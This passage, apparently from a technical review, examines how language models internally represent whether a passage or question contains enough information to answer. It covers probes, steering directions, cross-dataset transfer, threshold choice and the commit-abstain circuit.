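| Llama 3 8B, MuSiQue | 76.1 | 69.6 | 83.0 | 77.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, SQuAD 2.0 | 55.7 | 80.3 | 85.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, RepLiQA | 42.0 | 62.3 | 98.0 | 89.0 |
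| Gemma 3 12B, NQ | 75.3 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 80.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MuSiQue | 70.0 | 79.2 | 83.8 | 75.9 |

The classifier, a logistic regression on hidden states, scored highest in every row, beating the direction by an average of about three points for Llama and five for Gemma. The direction outperforms the classifier on a dataset that neither was set up on, which is the main argument for using it.

Lavi and colleagues conclude that the direction outperforms prompting, and for Llama it does on all four datasets. For Gemma, the advantage comes from RepLiQA, where the direction led the better prompt by almost 27 points because the model answered two thirds of the unanswerable questions even though it was offered the option to reply "unanswerable". On the other three datasets, Gemma already used that reply mostly at the right times, so the direction added little. Both averaged about 80, and Gemma's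 replies were more accurate on MuSiQue.

### Adding and subtracting the direction

To test whether the direction affects the models' behaviour, Lavi and colleagues added it to the hidden state at the chosen layer and position, at strengths from −2 to 2. Positive values push towards "insufficient". At a strength of 2, the models abstained on 96.8 per cent of unanswerable questions and 95.2 per cent of answerable ones. At −2, they abstained on 19.4 per cent of unanswerable questions and 2.0 per cent of answerable ones. With the same prompt and no steering, the models abstained on about 64 per cent of unanswerable test questions.

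In the negative case, the experiment pushes the hidden state the opposite way along the direction. The paper calls this ablation, a term that usually means removing a component. The two can have opposite effects. In the worked example, pushing input 3 two units towards "sufficient" changes (2, 0) to (3.6, 1.2). Its score rises from 1.6 to 3.6, just past the threshold of 3.5, so it now counts as sufficient. Removing the direction would give all four inputs a score of 0, so they would all count as insufficient.

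These results show that the later layers respond strongly to the direction. They don't show that steering makes a model better at telling the two kinds of question apart, since at full strength the model declined nearly everything. The size of the effect is also less surprising than it seems, because the researchers picked each direction for making "un" more likely when added, then measured the effect on the same validation questions they had used to pick it.

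The direction might therefore represent only an impending reply of "unanswerable", and nothing about the passage. If so, a score along the direction should be about as accurate as the replies. For Llama the score was more accurate on every dataset, by up to 28 points, so Llama's direction must carry information that its replies leave out. The results for Gemma on NQ and MuSiQue don't rule out that the direction represents only the impending reply.

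### Errors and mislabelled questions

Lavi and colleagues reviewed 100 questions that the direction had misclassified, 50 from SQuAD 2.0 and 50 from NQ, half of them labelled answerable. They attributed 53 of the errors to the direction itself and judged the dataset's label wrong in 26 cases. One NQ question, about where in the body the ileum is located, is labelled "unanswerable", although the passage calls the ileum the final part of the small intestine.

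Eighteen of the 26 wrong labels came from NQ. This is unsurprising because the replacement paragraph is the one from the same article that is most similar to the question, and nobody checked that it doesn't contain the answer.

The remaining 21 errors involved unclear cases. In 12, the answer was in the passage but without a clear link to the question. For instance, one passage lists officers of the House of Representatives who receive special office suites but doesn't say that they hold the top leadership positions the question asks about. Six questions had faulty grammar or spelling, such as one about a "MAC agent" where the passage has "MCA agent". In the other three, the passage made sense only with its title, which the prompt left out.

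The 26 per cent does not establish that the direction is more accurate than its scores suggest, because the researchers examined only the items that counted as errors. Some items that counted as correct probably have wrong labels too, and correcting those would lower the score. The analysis does show that no method could reach 100 per cent on these datasets without reproducing their labelling mistakes.

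### A signal that the replies ignore

The largest published gap between signal and behaviour comes from a 2026 forum post that was not peer-reviewed and tested only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The post mixed questions that nobody can answer, taken from the SelfAware dataset, with ordinary trivia questions, and its prompts contained no passages. A logistic regression on the hidden state at the last prompt token separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4 per cent at layer 15 of 32. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies on the two kinds of question, so always giving the same verdict scores 50 per cent.) Yet the model abstained on only 24.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

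The post's counts complicate this comparison, because the model also abstained on 641 of 2,337 answerable questions (27 per cent), slightly more often than on the unanswerable ones. Its abstentions therefore had almost no relation to the probe's judgement. Many may have been sensible, because a model with no passage to consult should decline a trivia question whose answer it can't recall. If so, they reflected missing knowledge, which is not what the probe detected.

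The probe may have detected topic or wording rather than answerability, because philosophical puzzles and trivia questions differ in all three. Another language model, with 3 billion parameters, labeled the model's replies, and the author checked only 15 of the labels by hand.

The post also found that, along the difference-of-means direction, the unanswerable questions Llama 3.1 answered had an average score of −1.82, further towards "unanswerable" than the ones it declined, at −1.47. In Slobodkin and colleagues' three-dimensional plots of hidden states, by contrast, unanswerable questions that the models answered lay between the answerable questions and the ones the models declined, as if the signal had been too weak to change the reply. A weak signal can't explain the result for Llama 3.1, but the wilder SelfAware questions may both score as more unanswerable and invite a playful answer.

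### Reading the state and asking the model

Asking a model to answer or abstain combines two tasks. Luo and colleagues separated them by asking only about sufficiency. After the passage and the question, their prompt reads "Does the passage contain enough information to answer the question?" and requests a 1 for enough or a 2 for not enough. They took the option with the higher score as the model's reply, and read the direction from the hidden state at the last token of the same prompt. These are the decision accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 test items per dataset, half of them insufficient:

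| Dataset | Asking | Direction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.000 |
| RepLiQA | 0.870 | 0.952 | +0.082 |
| MuSiQue-Curated | 0.589 | 0.793 | +0.204 |
| MuSiQue-Full | 0.535 | 0.700 | +0.165 |
| Mean | 0.713 | 0.825 | +0.113 |

Gains varied widely across the datasets in this average. There was no gain on SQuAD 2.0, and more than four fifths of the total came from two versions of the same dataset, on which the model's replies were little better than chance. Slobodkin and colleagues had found the same contrast in much older models: the probe had a clear advantage on MuSiQue but none on SQuAD 2.0 once the prompt included a hint.

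Luo and colleagues also trained two systems to make this judgement. An MLP writer, the small network that edits hidden states, averaged 0.842. LoRA, which trains a small correction to the model's weights, averaged 0.912 and reached 0.942 on MuSiQue-Curated. The direction therefore misses much of what a trained system can detect on a familiar dataset, though some of that may be specific to the dataset.

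### Why reading can beat asking

A weighted sum of numbers from the middle of a network can be more accurate than the network's own reply on the same run, partly because the two use different thresholds. The model replies "enough" whenever option 1 scores higher than option 2. As with "apple" and "banana" in the earlier table, option 1 could score higher every time, even if its lead were always larger on sufficient passages. A threshold on that lead would then classify every passage correctly. Luo and colleagues set such a threshold for the weighted sum. They place it at the median, which uses the information that half the passages are insufficient, and the model isn't given that information. A fairer test would also apply a median threshold to the difference between the two option scores.

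Slobodkin and colleagues found evidence that this happens in real replies. They had Flan-UL2 produce its three most probable replies to each SQuAD 2.0 question instead of one, and counted the question as declined if any of the three said it was unanswerable. F1 rose from 50.1 to 65.4, while exact-match accuracy on answerable questions stayed at 87.1 per cent. When only a lower-ranked reply said the question was unanswerable, that signal had reached the output, but the model had given an invented answer a higher probability.

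Like the probes that classified requests, the direction draws on labelled examples, here 1,200 passages from the same dataset. A model that is simply asked whether a passage suffices has to rely on its own understanding of "enough information". This difference matters most for unusual material. SQuAD 2.0 is old and widely used, so models may have seen many similar questions in training, with "unanswerable" as the correct answer. That would explain why asking works so well there, although neither study tests this.

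The remaining possibility is that the later layers fail to turn a good signal into the right word. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) ask whether models fail to recognise an unanswerable question or fail to connect that recognition to abstention. Their unanswerable questions have no answer for formal reasons, such as asking for the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined, or calling a text function on a number. In models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single linear direction separated these questions from answerable ones, so a lack of recognisable signal is unlikely to be the main problem, and the problem doesn't appear to be limited to small models.

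The threshold and the faulty connection need different remedies. If the two option scores already rank passages correctly, moving the threshold would be enough, without access to the hidden states. If the signal fades before it reaches the scores, it has to be read from an earlier layer, or the way later layers process it has to change.

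## What the sufficiency signal detects and how far it transfers

A direction that separates sufficient from insufficient inputs may detect something easier to detect than a missing answer. Luo and colleagues encountered this problem in a test they built from αNLI, the task of choosing between two explanations for a pair of observations. They made four versions of each item. One keeps both observations, two drop one observation each and still count as answerable, and the last replaces both with unrelated text.

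Suppose the observations are "Ana left her bicycle outside the shop" and "Ana walked home", and the possible explanations are that someone stole the bicycle or that Ana bought a lock. If we replace the observations with "The council approved the budget" and "It rained on the coast all week", nothing supports either explanation. But a detector could tell this version apart without determining what the explanations require, just by checking whether Ana or a bicycle appears in both the observations and the explanations.

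The difference of averages already separated the full version from the replaced one at layer 11, with an AUROC of 0.905. The researchers think this is too early for a judgement of sufficiency to have formed, and conclude that the replacement leaves a surface trace. They don't establish where such a judgement could first form, so the layer number alone is weak evidence, and they learned more by changing what they removed.

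### Removing a whole text or a single sentence

Luo and colleagues applied the αNLI direction to RepLiQA and to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. When they replaced the whole passage with unrelated text, the AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 at every model size. It dropped to between 0.56 and 0.68, not far above chance, when they deleted only the sentence containing the answer from the RepLiQA documents.

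The αNLI direction therefore seems to detect whether the text and the question belong together, but hardly whether the text contains the answer. This matters because a search system that retrieves passages by topic will often return one on the right subject that lacks the needed fact.

The hidden states may still contain a finer signal. The researchers fitted the direction on crude replacements, and one fitted on answer-sentence deletions might do better. Some documents may also imply the answer in another sentence, which would make the label "insufficient" wrong and lower the score. Luo and colleagues rejected both sets as benchmarks because one was too easy and the other too hard to separate the systems they were comparing. They base their main claims on human-labeled datasets instead.

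MuSiQue is the most useful of those datasets here because its unanswerable versions replace the decisive paragraph with a similar one, so a detector that only tracks topic should do badly on it. The direction's decision accuracy on the curated version is 0.793, which is lower than on SQuAD 2.0 or RepLiQA but well above chance.

### What the words of the prompt already reveal

To test for telltale vocabulary, Kamiński and colleagues trained a classifier on only the text of the prompt. It used TF-IDF features, which count how often each word occurs and give more weight to words that few documents contain. On their maths and passage datasets, probes on hidden states scored 0.44 to 0.72 higher than this classifier in AUROC, which ranges from 0 to 1.

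The word classifier scored 0.48 on MuSiQue. On SUM, which pairs each solvable maths problem with an almost identical unsolvable one, it scored 0.24, far below chance. This is probably because the classifier is trained on one problem from a pair and tested on the other, which has nearly the same words but the opposite label. A probe that recognised only wording would make the same mistake, so the probes' high scores on these sets are good evidence that they detect something other than wording.

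However, TF-IDF counts the words of a prompt without comparing the question with the passage. It can't detect that a name in the question is missing from the passage, the kind of cue that would identify the replaced bicycle story. A low TF-IDF score therefore rules out telltale vocabulary, but not a simple check for overlap between question and passage.

By contrast, the word classifier reached an AUROC of 0.94 on SelfAware, where the unanswerable questions are ones that nobody can answer. It scored this high because the dataset takes its answerable questions from factual quizzes and its unanswerable ones from elsewhere. This supports the earlier suspicion that the probe in the forum post on Llama 3.1 detected wording rather than answerability.

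In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained a probe to predict, before the first word of the reply, whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer. He tested three small models on ConfabQA, a set of 784 factual questions without passages, so the test concerns missing knowledge rather than missing context. He also trained four classifiers on features of the question, such as its words, length and subject area. His main measure was the margin by which the probe beat the best of these classifiers.

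The probe beat the best text classifier by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B the margin was 2.2 points, which is within the variation between test splits. Kazei takes the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four text classifiers, so a margin of a point or two can arise by chance.

The Qwen result would be hard to interpret without this control, because all 147 of Qwen's refusals came on questions about events after its training cutoff, and nearly all of those questions name a year. Text features alone identified post-cutoff questions with 94 to 95 per cent accuracy. When Kazei compared refusals and wrong answers only among the post-cutoff questions, the probe's margin rose to 9.6 points, so the year can't explain the margin.

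The probe's extra information seems to be that the model is about to start a refusal, which may not reflect a sense of ignorance. Kazei passed the probe's direction through the unembedding step to find the tokens it makes more likely, and the top ten were all forms of "as". Qwen's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff". When Kazei used a probe on the same model to predict whether the answer would be correct, it beat the text classifiers by at most 3 points, and on obscure facts it did 2.5 points worse.

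### The same judgement on a new dataset

A direction that depends on the quirks of one dataset should fail on others. Luo and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with the four question-answering datasets described earlier, which give twelve ordered source-target pairs. They compared the fixed direction with two systems trained to make the same judgement, the MLP writer and LoRA. The table gives mean decision accuracies.

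| | Same dataset | New dataset | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction | 0.825 | 0.802 | −2.3 |
| MLP writer | 0.842 | 0.678 | −16.4 |
| LoRA | 0.912 | 0.689 | −22.2 |
| Asking the model | 0.713 | 0.713 | none |

LoRA was the most accurate method on all four datasets when trained on them, but on new datasets both trained systems did worse than asking the model. The same reversal appeared in Mistral-7B and in the 1.5B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5, where the direction lost at most 3.4 points and the trained systems lost at least 13.5.

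Again, the direction's advantage over asking the model varies by dataset. On SQuAD 2.0, directions from the other three datasets averaged 0.846, slightly below the 0.856 from asking. They beat asking by about 3 points on RepLiQA and by 16 to 17 points on the two versions of MuSiQue.

Luo and colleagues attribute the reversal to training absorbing the traits of the source dataset. The direction also depends on labels, so labels alone can't be the cause. The methods use labels differently, and a toy example shows why that could matter.

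Suppose the first number in a hidden state reflects sufficiency on every dataset. It averages 4 for sufficient inputs and 0 for insufficient ones, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. The second number reflects a quirk of the source dataset, such as how its writers phrased unanswerable questions. It averages 1 and 0, but with a standard deviation of only 0.1. If the two numbers vary independently and follow normal distributions, the best linear classifier weights each by the difference in averages divided by the variance:

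first weight = 4 / 2² = 1

second weight = 1 / 0.1² = 100

The classifier relies almost entirely on the quirk because it is so consistent. The direction ignores the variation within groups and weights the two numbers 4 to 1. Now suppose that on a new dataset the second number has the same average in both groups and a standard deviation of 0.5. The AUROCs are:

| | Source dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
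| Trained classifier | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Direction | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The direction still mostly reflects the real signal only because the quirk shifts the averages less than the signal does. If the quirk shifted the average by 20 instead of 1, the direction would mostly reflect the quirk too.

The comparison by Luo and colleagues also favours the direction because they reset its threshold to the median score on each new dataset, while the trained systems kept the decision rule they had learned. In a related experiment, they trained the MLP writer to choose between two answers and "cannot answer", then reset its threshold on the new dataset too. This recovered 6 to 8 points of answer-or-abstain accuracy. For example, a writer trained on MuSiQue and tested on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, rose from 0.682 to 0.744. They conclude that most of the transfer gap in that experiment came from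 the decision rule. The untrained model still did better, reaching 0.784 when they gave it the "cannot answer" option and adjusted its threshold the same way.

The paper's negative results include a fairer comparison. The researchers fitted a small classifier and a direction on hidden states from three datasets, tested both on the fourth, and set both thresholds without labels. On SQuAD 2.0, answer-or-abstain accuracy was 0.797 for the classifier and 0.827 for the direction. On RepLiQA it was 0.687 and 0.721, and on MuSiQue-Curated it was 0.625 for both. These figures also count the model's own abstentions, which hides part of the difference between the two methods. They still suggest that the direction transfers better, but that much of its 11 to 12 point lead in the main comparison was due to the threshold.

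### Weaker transfer in a smaller model

Luo and colleagues also fitted a direction on each of five datasets and measured its AUROC on all of them, which requires no threshold. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Fitted on | αNLI | HellaSwag | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | 0.986 | 0.748 | 0.648 | 0.465 | 0.677 |
| HellaSwag | 0.923 | 0.905 | 0.648 | 0.480 | 0.657 |
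| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.766 | 0.872 | 0.863 | 0.941 | 0.817 |
| RepLiQA | 0.919 | 0.599 | 0.552 | 0.999 | 0.616 |
| MuSiQue | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.949 | 0.832 |

Over the 20 cells where the two datasets differ, the mean is 0.740. The lowest value, 0.465, is slightly worse than guessing. In the 7B model, the mean is 0.879 and the lowest value is 0.766.

The directions fitted on αNLI and HellaSwag, where the insufficient items contain replaced text, score between 0.465 and 0.677 on the three question-answering datasets. The directions from SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue score at least 0.766 on every dataset. Replacement would produce this pattern if it created an easy cue that ordinary unanswerable questions lack. But RepLiQA doesn't fit this explanation, because its direction is close to chance on SQuAD 2.0 even though people labelled its questions as answerable or not.

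The 1.5B model's direction transferred better in the main comparison, where it lost only a few points, than in the table. This may be because the two experiments chose layers differently. The main comparison used the layer where the effect of steering rose sharply, while the table uses the layer with the highest AUROC on the source dataset. RepLiQA is so easy that many layers may score almost perfectly on it, in which case a high AUROC does little to predict which layer will work on other datasets.

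Results from the 3B model also show that a fixed direction transfers well only when it is read at a suitable layer. Choosing the layer by AUROC on the full version of MuSiQue led to layer 34 of 36. Using the direction from that layer to decide when to abstain gave an answer-or-abstain accuracy of 0.646 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 0.672 for the model's own replies.

Kazei found a similar mismatch with probes for whether an answer is correct. High accuracy on the source dataset did not predict which probe would transfer. Within single datasets, the probe for Gemma 2 2B beat the baseline of always guessing the more common label by the largest margin. On other datasets it did worse than this baseline on average, while the probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept 81 per cent of its margin.

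### Where to put the threshold

Even a direction that ranks every input correctly needs a threshold, and the median is right only if half of the inputs are insufficient. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs lack the needed information, and all 100 score below the other 900. The AUROC is 1, but a median threshold rejects the lowest 500, which are the 100 insufficient inputs and 400 sufficient ones. Decision accuracy is then 60 per cent, whereas a system that never abstained would reach 90 per cent.

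With a perfect ranking, if π is the share of insufficient inputs, the median threshold misjudges a share of

|0.5 − π|

When 90 per cent of inputs are insufficient, the error is again 40 per cent, but the system answers 400 questions that it should have declined. A better ranking barely reduces this error. If the scores in each group follow normal distributions with equal spread and the AUROC is 0.9, the median threshold misjudges about 41 per cent of inputs when π is 0.1, compared with 40 per cent for a perfect ranking.

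Luo and colleagues allow for this on the four-version αNLI test by setting the threshold at the 25th percentile, because one version in four is insufficient. Outside a constructed test, someone has to estimate the share of insufficient inputs, though this needn't take many labels. With 100 randomly chosen and labelled inputs, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points, if the true share is 10 per cent. But the method then needs labels from the new dataset, and the estimate goes out of date if users start asking different questions.

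Keeping the old threshold for a new kind of question can be just as bad. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on some kinds of question, converted their scores into probabilities, and made the system abstain on other kinds whenever the probability of a missing answer passed 0.5. With two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Granite 4.1 8B, the system abstained on 94 to 99 per cent of maths problems and on none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions, although half the questions in each set were unanswerable. The probes still ranked questions within each dataset better than chance in seven of eight cases. No single threshold made these systems as accurate as a one-line prompt that told the model to abstain when it should.

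### Different kinds of missing information

Kamiński and colleagues tested whether a missing premise, an unhelpful passage and a question no one knows the answer to produce the same signal. They used two datasets of each kind and six models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and trained a logistic regression on each dataset. The classifiers transferred reliably between datasets of the same kind, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 between the two maths datasets and 0.77 to 0.90 between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue.

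Transfer between maths problems and passages depended on the layer. At a layer chosen for its accuracy on four of the datasets, scores between maths and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. When the researchers chose the layer using all six datasets, that range widened to between 0.38 and 0.94. Some scores between maths and MuSiQue were then as low as 0.17, which means the probe mostly ranked the inputs in the wrong order.

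A probe trained on SelfAware had an AUROC of about 0.995 on that dataset but scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on the SUM maths problems. Models may represent "nobody knows" separately from "the problem omits something", or the probe may have relied on wording that doesn't help with maths. To check, the researchers removed from the hidden states whatever TF-IDF features could predict. The probe still worked on SelfAware, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92, and its score on SUM rose above 0.65 in three of the six models.

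The angles between the directions were also inconclusive. The direction for unknowable questions was further from the other two than they were from each other, but the gap disappeared or reversed when the researchers rescaled the hidden states to even out their natural variation, and they leave the question open. Their probes were trained classifiers, which Lavi and colleagues found transfer less well than a difference of averages, so the method may explain part of the weak transfer.

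### Conversations that become answerable

In conversation, a prompt may lack information only because the user hasn't finished giving it. Kamiński and colleagues wrote 423 conversations in which a user reveals one detail per turn, and labelled each turn by whether the details so far were enough to answer the question. In one, the user wants to know how much a muffin sale will raise. Selling all 6 trays of 12 muffins at $2 a muffin would raise $144, but the user gives a quarter of the muffins away, so the right answer is $108.

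Probes trained on single questions failed on conversations. At the middle and late layers, where they work best on single questions, their AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of the four models tested. Even at each model's best layer, the probe's score entered the "sufficient" range too early in 74 to 98 per cent of conversations, by one to two turns on average.

Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached 0.93, but so did a score based only on how far the conversation had progressed, because by later turns the user has more often given enough information. Among turns with the same number, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81, and a TF-IDF classifier on the user's words scored 0.79. The hidden states contain the information, but these results give no sign that the probes capture more than the user's words do.

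The researchers then had the system ask a clarifying question whenever such a probe indicated missing information. A simulated user answered with one detail it had not yet revealed. The table gives the share of conversations that ended in a correct result.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.764 | 0.598 | 0.506 | 0.811 |
| Questions at random times | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.300 | 0.584 |
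| Questions when the probe indicates | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.853 |
| Questions according to the true labels | 0.721 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.861 |
| Recap of all details before answering | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.631 | 0.856 |

The probe timed the questions far better than chance, and using the true labels instead would have added at most 0.08. But asking at those times clearly beat not intervening in only two models, and it did harm in Qwen. Missed gaps mattered little because a model that answered too early usually corrected itself when the next detail arrived. In the muffin conversation, Qwen answered $144 at the third turn, then changed to $108 once it learned about the donation.

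In Qwen and Granite, a recap of everything the user had said did significantly better than the probe, and it requires no access to hidden states. Another rule kept the model asking until the user had nothing left to reveal, even after the labels counted the information as sufficient. In every model, this rule did better than asking at random times, asking when the probe indicated, or asking according to the true labels. But it required knowing how many details the script contained, which a real system wouldn't know.

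## What happens when hidden states are changed directly

A probe shows what a classifier can extract from a hidden state, but the layers above may respond to something else. Researchers test this by changing the hidden state while the model runs and comparing the reply with that of an unedited run. If h is the hidden state and d is a direction of length 1, the usual interventions are:

| Intervention | New hidden state | What a changed reply indicates |
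|---|---|---|
| Adding | h + αd, for a chosen strength α | Later layers respond to movement along d |
| Ablating | h − (h · d)d | The reply depended on what h contained along d |
| Patching | The hidden state from another run | The copied state contains something that made the two runs differ |

Researchers can also ablate or patch the output of a single attention head or MLP instead of the whole hidden state.

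In the earlier toy example, the hidden state is (1, 2, 5), and the model writes "banana" although the third number indicates "apple". Adding (0, 0, −10) changes the state to (1, 2, −5). A probe would now report "banana" as the right answer, but "apple" and "banana" still score 1 and 2, so the reply stays the same. The probe read the third number accurately, but that number doesn't affect the output.

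Adding (2, 0, 0) instead raises the score of "apple" to 3, and the model gives the right answer. But the same vector would also push the model towards "apple" on prompts where "banana" is right. A corrected answer is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher also counts the right answers that the vector makes wrong.

### Random vectors as controls

A large enough change to a hidden state, in any direction, alters the reply, and some of the altered replies will look like successes. Du and Hu encountered this when they pushed Mistral 7B towards treating answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions as unanswerable. At the highest strength, they first measured an effect of 34 percentage points, but it fell to 4 when they excluded replies that had become degenerate text.

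The standard control is a random vector of the same length. If it changes as many replies as d does, the direction of d isn't what mattered. Equal length doesn't guarantee equal disturbance, though, because a model may react strongly to a small push in one direction and hardly at all to the same push in another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore match vectors by their side effect on ordinary sentences that have nothing to do with the task:

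K = average over sentences of Σ p₀(t) ln( p₀(t) / p₁(t) )

Here p₀(t) is the probability of next token t without the vector, p₁(t) is its probability with the vector, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the vector changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The sentence then contributes 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. The researchers compare vectors at strengths that give the same K. They warn that vectors that disturb ordinary sentences equally may not disturb the task equally.

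### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that decide between answering and abstaining. They collected 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "I", and counted every other token as the start of an answer. Their commit-abstain margin is

Δ = (highest score of any answering token) − (highest score of any abstaining token)

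A model leans towards answering when Δ is zero or more. The sign of Δ matched what the model did in its full reply in 97.6 per cent of cases.

The experiments covered ten models on three datasets, which gives 30 settings. The datasets are SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue, and KUQ, which contains questions without a definitive answer. The table averages the published results over the ten models.

| | AUROC of the margin | Unanswerable, leans towards answering | Answerable, leans towards abstaining |
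|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |
| Mean | 0.81 | 27% | 29% |

The margin separates the two kinds of question better than chance in all 30 settings, so information about answerability reaches the scores. But the models still lean towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11 per cent for Qwen3.5 9B to 41 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. The paper concentrates on this error, but the opposite one is just as common, so an explanation of why models abstain too little covers only half of the mistakes. On MuSiQue, where the margin ranks questions best, the models lean towards abstaining on four in ten questions they could have answered.

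To find the components responsible, the researchers split the margin into contributions. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the margin is the sum of one contribution from each attention head and MLP, plus a remainder for the embedding and constants. If four components contribute +1, +3, +2 and −4, and the remainder is zero, the margin is +2 and the model answers, even though the last component pushed hard towards abstaining.

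The search for the important components goes as follows:

1. Attach a gate to each candidate component, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its output. Leave the model's weights alone and train only the gates, so that the margin rises on answerable questions and falls on unanswerable ones.
2. Continue the training with added pressure to open every gate. Some gates stay closed anyway, and the researchers call their components abstention-promoting.
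3. Go back to the result of step 1 and continue with pressure to close every gate. The components whose gates stay open are called commitment-promoting.
4. Repeat with ten random starting points, and keep the components that get the same label in at least eight.

The components that remain form the commit-abstain circuit. It contains 2.0 to 11.8 per cent of a model's components (median 5.2 per cent), and about a quarter of the circuit's components are MLPs. The circuit's contributions alone reproduce the sign of the margin in 88 per cent of cases.

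### What the circuit's components do

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that commitment builds up in the earlier layers and that abstention signals arrive later and are often too weak to reverse it. The timing is supported quite directly by unanswerable questions where a model ends up abstaining. On these, the contributions still push towards answering through the first 80 per cent of the layers, and their total drops sharply only after that. Components that promote commitment also outnumber the others up to that depth in all ten models, though in half of them the ratio is only between 1.1 and 1.3 to one.

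The claim about weak abstention signals is less secure because the two labels are misleading. A gate opens or closes depending on whether its component contributes more to the margin on answerable or unanswerable questions. The sign of the contribution doesn't matter, as three examples show (the third is the paper's own).

| Contribution on answerable questions | On unanswerable questions | Difference | Label |
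|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | +2 | Commitment-promoting |
| 0 | −2 | +2 | Commitment-promoting |
| +0.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 | Abstention-promoting |

The second component's only effect is to push the model towards abstaining on unanswerable questions, yet it counts as commitment-promoting. The third always pushes the model towards answering, most strongly when the question is unanswerable.

This may explain why ablating the commitment-promoting components made the models answer more, a result the researchers call counterintuitive. Flips from abstaining to answering came to 31.7 per cent, against 3.4 per cent in the other direction. The margin's AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, while ablating random sets of the same size lowered it by 0.069. These components therefore contribute much of the models' ability to tell the two kinds of question apart, and the random control makes this the best-supported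 finding about the circuit.

The researchers also amplified each group by multiplying its outputs. The figures, which cover multipliers of up to 3, are the shares of each kind of question on which the models made the wrong choice.

| | Unanswerable, answered | Answerable, abstained |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |

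Here the labels do fit the behaviour. But amplifying either group reduces one error and increases the other, and the average of the two barely changes (30.8 per cent without amplification, 31.4 and 30.6 per cent with it). Moving the threshold on the margin would have much the same effect.

With multipliers of 10 or more, amplifying the commitment-promoting group almost eliminated false abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting group never eliminated unsupported answers. Nguyen and colleagues take this asymmetry as evidence that abstention signals are intrinsically weaker, but it could also result from how they count answers. Multipliers this large overwhelm everything else in the residual stream, so the model may produce almost any token. Since all but 17 tokens count as the start of an answer, meaningless output would usually count as commitment. Amplifying random components by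 the same factors would help distinguish these explanations.

The circuit's contributions help predict whether a question is answerable, whatever the labels mean. The researchers trained a small network on these contributions, and it was right 81.4 per cent of the time, compared with 69.2 per cent for the sign of the margin and 69.4 per cent for a network of the same size that used random components. HaMI, an existing detector that uses full hidden states, averaged 79.2 per cent.

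### Abstention as the default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives an earlier account with the opposite starting point, in which a circuit in one of the company's Claude models favours "can't answer" by default. A familiar name suppresses this circuit, which lets the model answer. If the name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact, the suppression is a mistake and the model makes something up.

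This account concerns recall from the weights, where recognising a name is a reasonable sign that an answer exists. It is a poor sign when the answer should come from a passage, because a passage can mention a famous person without giving the fact needed to answer the question. If the same circuit operated there, models should answer too readily whenever the names are well known. The MuSiQue results don't fit this prediction, since the models mostly erred by abstaining even though the questions are built on Wikipedia articles. The two accounts describe different models and different kinds of missing information, so both could be right about their own cases.

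### Recognising an impossible question

Du and Hu ask whether the signal that a question is impossible feeds into the mechanism that models use to refuse harmful requests. Earlier work had found that a single direction controls those refusals. This direction is the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. If models reused this mechanism for impossible questions, the direction that signals an impossible question should point the same way as the refusal direction.

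They measured this in 11 models on maths and code questions, for 22 combinations. They removed the 100 directions along which answerable prompts vary most, since these mainly reflect topic and format. In what remained, the difference of averages separated impossible from answerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.939. They call this the recognition direction. Its cosine with the refusal direction averaged 0.087, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

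That low figure depends partly on the removal step. Without it, the cosine averaged 0.240 and reached 0.781 in one case. The researchers attribute about four fifths of the cosine to topic and format, which both directions capture.

The researchers also compared six instruction-trained models with base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Instruction training changed the cosine between the two directions by at most 0.11, and the recognition direction already worked in the base models, with a mean AUROC of about 0.98. The two directions were already nearly perpendicular in the base models, so the training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests didn't push them apart.

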